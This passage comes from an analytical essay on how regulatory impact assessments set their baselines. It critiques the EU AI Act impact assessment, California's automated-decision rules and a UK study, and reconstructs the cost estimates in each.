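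These scores are more than 15 years old and predate all the frontier AI laws in force today, so they are weak evidence of how well agencies work now. The standard behind them is less dated, because the reviewers drew it partly from the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force again. Mercatus also has its own viewpoint. It describes its mission as advancing "a free, prosperous, and civil society", and Ellig and Broughel readily treat a doubtful baseline as a reason not to regulate.

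Ellig and Broughel's discussion of a 2012 EPA rule on greenhouse gases from new coal-fired power plants shows both the strength and the slant of their approach. EPA expected nobody to build such plants during the period it analyzed, so it forecast no costs or benefits from the rule. Ellig and Broughel call this good analysis because EPA didn't claim credit for a change that was already happening. They then ask why EPA issued a rule at all, and suggest that it could have waited to see whether energy costs changed.

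That advice is reasonable when waiting does little harm, as may be true for power plants that take years to build. It is weaker for a rule on releasing open-weight models above some level of capability. If no developer plans such a release, the rule costs little, but if the forecast is wrong, a rule adopted afterwards can't recall the model. Ellig and Broughel have a stronger complaint that EPA did little analysis of the case in which companies do build new plants, because when the main baseline makes a rule's effect zero, the whole argument for the rule depends on the alternative baseline.

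They also criticise the Department of Labor for a 2010 proposal on coal dust in mines. The department assumed that the number of citations for violations would stay at the previous year's level, without giving evidence or looking at earlier years. An AI regulator could easily do the same with last year's count of unlicensed training runs. Whittington argues more generally that assuming no change is also a forecast and needs support like any other.

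The errors can be very large when an agency looks back over decades. In 1997 EPA estimated that the Clean Air Act had produced benefits of $6 trillion to $50 trillion. In its scenario without the Act, six US metropolitan areas would have had worse air than Bombay, according to a Mercatus study that Ellig and Broughel quote. Ellig and Broughel consider this unrealistic because cities might have cleaned their air for other reasons, though they offer no estimate of their own. The same comparison is easy to make for AI rules. If an assessment forecasts far more harm without a rule than any country without such a rule has experienced, the assessor should explain why.

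### The European Commission's assessment of the AI Act

In 2021 the European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act. The no-action baseline included no EU law specifically about AI, but the Commission assumed that its revisions of the rules on machinery and product safety would continue, and that the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, then only proposals, would start to apply. It also expected industry to keep writing voluntary codes.

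The baseline contained forecasts of €32 billion to €66 billion for the EU AI market in 2025, but no forecast of what AI systems would be able to do. The Commission said that safety risks and violations of fundamental rights might grow, without estimating by how much. It recognised that a no-action scenario should include public reaction. In March 2020, a forecaster had predicted that the facial recognition market would grow by 14.5 percent a year, but by June IBM had left that market, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to the police.

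To estimate costs, the Commission assumed full compliance with the Act and then deducted work that companies would do anyway. For an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, duties on data, documentation and information for users would cost a company with normal business practices at most about €10,800. The Commission estimated that such companies would already do about a third of this work, which left €6,000 to €7,000. That is roughly 4 percent of the development cost, though the Commission reported it as 4 to 5 percent.

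It then applied this percentage to its highest forecast of AI investment in 2025, €65 billion, and got about €3 billion if the Act covered all AI. Because it expected only 5 to 15 percent of systems to count as high-risk, its estimate for the proposal was €100 million to €500 million, plus around €100 million for verification.

The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank critical of the proposal, started from the same assessment but reached a much higher figure, claiming that the Act would add 17 percent to all AI spending and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a research institute that had worked on the cost study behind the Commission's figures, replied that this estimate covered every AI system and left out the deduction for normal business practice.

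The 17 percent is easy to reconstruct. Adding €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, which the Commission counted only for companies that don't follow normal practice, and €7,764 for human oversight, which users would pay for, brings the total to €29,277, or 17 percent of €170,000. Applying both percentages to the €65 billion separates the two disagreements:

| Share of AI that the Act covers | Cost in 2025 at 4.5% of investment | Cost in 2025 at 17% |
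|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0.15 billion | €0.55 billion |
| 15% | €0.44 billion | €1.66 billion |
| 100% | €2.9 billion | €11 billion |

The highest figure is about 75 times the lowest. Coverage accounts for a factor of 20, and the treatment of existing work and users' costs accounts for a factor of nearly 4. Even the highest figure is well below €30 billion, apparently because the Center added up several years of investment while the Commission's estimate was for 2025 alone. CEPS was right that applying 17 percent to all AI spending misrepresents a law aimed at high-risk systems. But the Commission's figure depended on a list of high-risk uses that legislators had not yet agreed on.

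The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to check its products. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, says in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that he included this cost, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had these procedures.

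The staff were right to leave out spending that would happen anyway, but they should have given a figure instead of saying "most". Suppose 1,000 companies needed such a system and each new one cost €200,000. If 90 percent already had one, the Act would add €20 million in costs. If only 40 percent did, it would add €120 million, which is more than the low end of the Commission's range for compliance costs.

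The Commission argued that companies with high-risk products would take above-average precautions even without the Act, because a sceptical public would expect them to, and that the Act would therefore cost them less than it had estimated. Neither side seems to have asked whether the Act's benefits should be reduced for the same reason. Because the Commission put no number on the harm, nobody can check whether it did reduce them.

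The assessment is of limited use for frontier AI because none of the options the Commission compared in 2021 included separate duties for general-purpose models. Anyone evaluating those duties therefore needs a new baseline.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's assessment is more explicit about its assumptions, which makes its weak points easier to find. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the California Privacy Protection Agency, estimated the effects of draft privacy rules. The rules would require many businesses to audit their cybersecurity and assess the risks of using personal data. Businesses would also have to tell consumers about certain automated decisions and often let them opt out. The assessment estimated a first-year cost of $3.5 billion.

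Behnke and colleagues used a with-law baseline, which assumed that existing law continued, everyone complied with it fully, and no new legislation was passed. They counted only the "regulatory delta", the difference between the existing requirements and the new ones. They also left out the costs to companies with no physical presence in California. That would be a serious omission in evaluating a frontier AI rule that covered developers based elsewhere.

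The full-compliance assumption had the largest effect on the cost estimate for risk assessments. Behnke and colleagues reasoned that laws against unfair business practices already require companies to weigh the benefits of using personal data against the harm to consumers. They therefore estimated that the new rules would add only 120 hours of organising and record-keeping per company, at a cost of $6,768. They acknowledged that a complete assessment typically occupies several people for months and would cost much more.

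Whether companies already do this work depends on what they do in practice, and a general duty not to act unfairly may not have led many of them to write anything down. Suppose a complete assessment takes 600 hours and half the companies currently do none of it. At the same hourly rate, the average cost becomes $20,304 per company, and the total for risk assessments rises from $207 million to about $620 million. The benefits should rise too, because half the companies would be assessing these risks for the first time.

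For cybersecurity audits, Behnke and colleagues took account of what companies already do. On advice from industry, they assumed that 10 percent of the smallest companies covered, 20 percent of medium-sized ones and half of the largest already used a recognised security framework, and that having one would reduce the cost of an audit by 30 percent. This deduction lowers the estimated first-year cost of the audits only slightly, from about $2.17 billion to $2.05 billion, because most of the cost falls on companies that have no such framework.

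The part of the assessment closest to AI has the weakest baseline. Behnke and colleagues had no data on how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy law used automated decision-making in the ways the rules describe. They tried three shares:

| Share of businesses affected | Businesses | First-year cost at the middle of the range per business |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $358 million |
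| 50% | 26,163 | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $1,431 million |

They then used the average of the three results, $835 million, in their model of the state's economy. Averaging treats the three shares as equally likely, and they gave no evidence for that. The average is also higher than the middle case, because 100 percent is further from 50 percent than 25 percent is. If the same shares apply to risk assessments, the first-year cost of the whole package ranges from about $2.9 billion to $4.2 billion. A legislator would learn more from that range than from the single figure of $3.5 billion.

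Behnke and colleagues also wrote that there was "no way to estimate" how the use of automated decision-making would grow, although they expected it to grow rapidly. Even so, they forecast that yearly costs after the first year would start at $250 million and fall to $125 million. One of their reasons was that other jurisdictions would pass similar laws, which would account for part of the cost, but their baseline was supposed to exclude future legislation.

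A modest growth forecast would have been better than none. If the share of businesses affected rose by 5 percentage points a year, about 2,600 businesses would have to comply for the first time each year, at a cost of roughly $72 million. That cost alone would be more than half of the $125 million forecast for the later years.

The assessment also counted the Colorado AI Act among the laws that already required some of the work. A baseline that relies on another state's law needs an update if that state delays, changes or repeals it.

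California also narrowed its rules. The agency's board approved the narrower version on 24 July 2025, according to Metaverse Law's *CCPA Draft Regulations Sent for Final Approval* (2025), and the new obligations start on 1 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025). An evaluator who compared actual costs with the $3.5 billion forecast would find an apparent saving, but part of it would come from requirements the agency dropped. To score the forecast fairly, the evaluator first has to recalculate it for the rules the agency adopted.

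### Baselines that measure the size of the industry

The UK government commissioned a similar comparison before choosing an approach to AI regulation. The consultancy Frontier Economics (2023) built its baseline from the revenues of the AI market, the number of AI firms and products, and venture capital investment. It then compared two frameworks (a central AI regulator and changes to the rules for each sector) against "no further AI-specific regulation". It modelled how each framework would affect firms' costs, bans on certain systems and consumers' trust in AI.

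Such a baseline suits a government that wants to know how regulation would affect its AI industry. It can't support an estimate of catastrophic risk, because even a very dangerous model has no customers or revenue until it is released. The European and Californian assessments have the same gap. An assessor who reuses any of these baselines for a frontier rule would have to write the capability forecast from scratch.
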